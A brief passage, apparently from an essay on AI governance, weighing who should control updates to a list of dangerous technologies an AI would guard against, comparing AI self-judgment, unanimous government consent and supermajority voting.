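Someone would also have to control updates to the list. If the AI could add whatever it judged dangerous, it would effectively have a broad mandate. If every government had to agree, a country developing a new weapon could keep it off the list. Requiring a large majority of countries to agree would be a reasonable compromise, but it would still leave the world unprotected from a new technology while they argued, and it would give anyone who wanted to misuse the AI a legal way to expand its powers.
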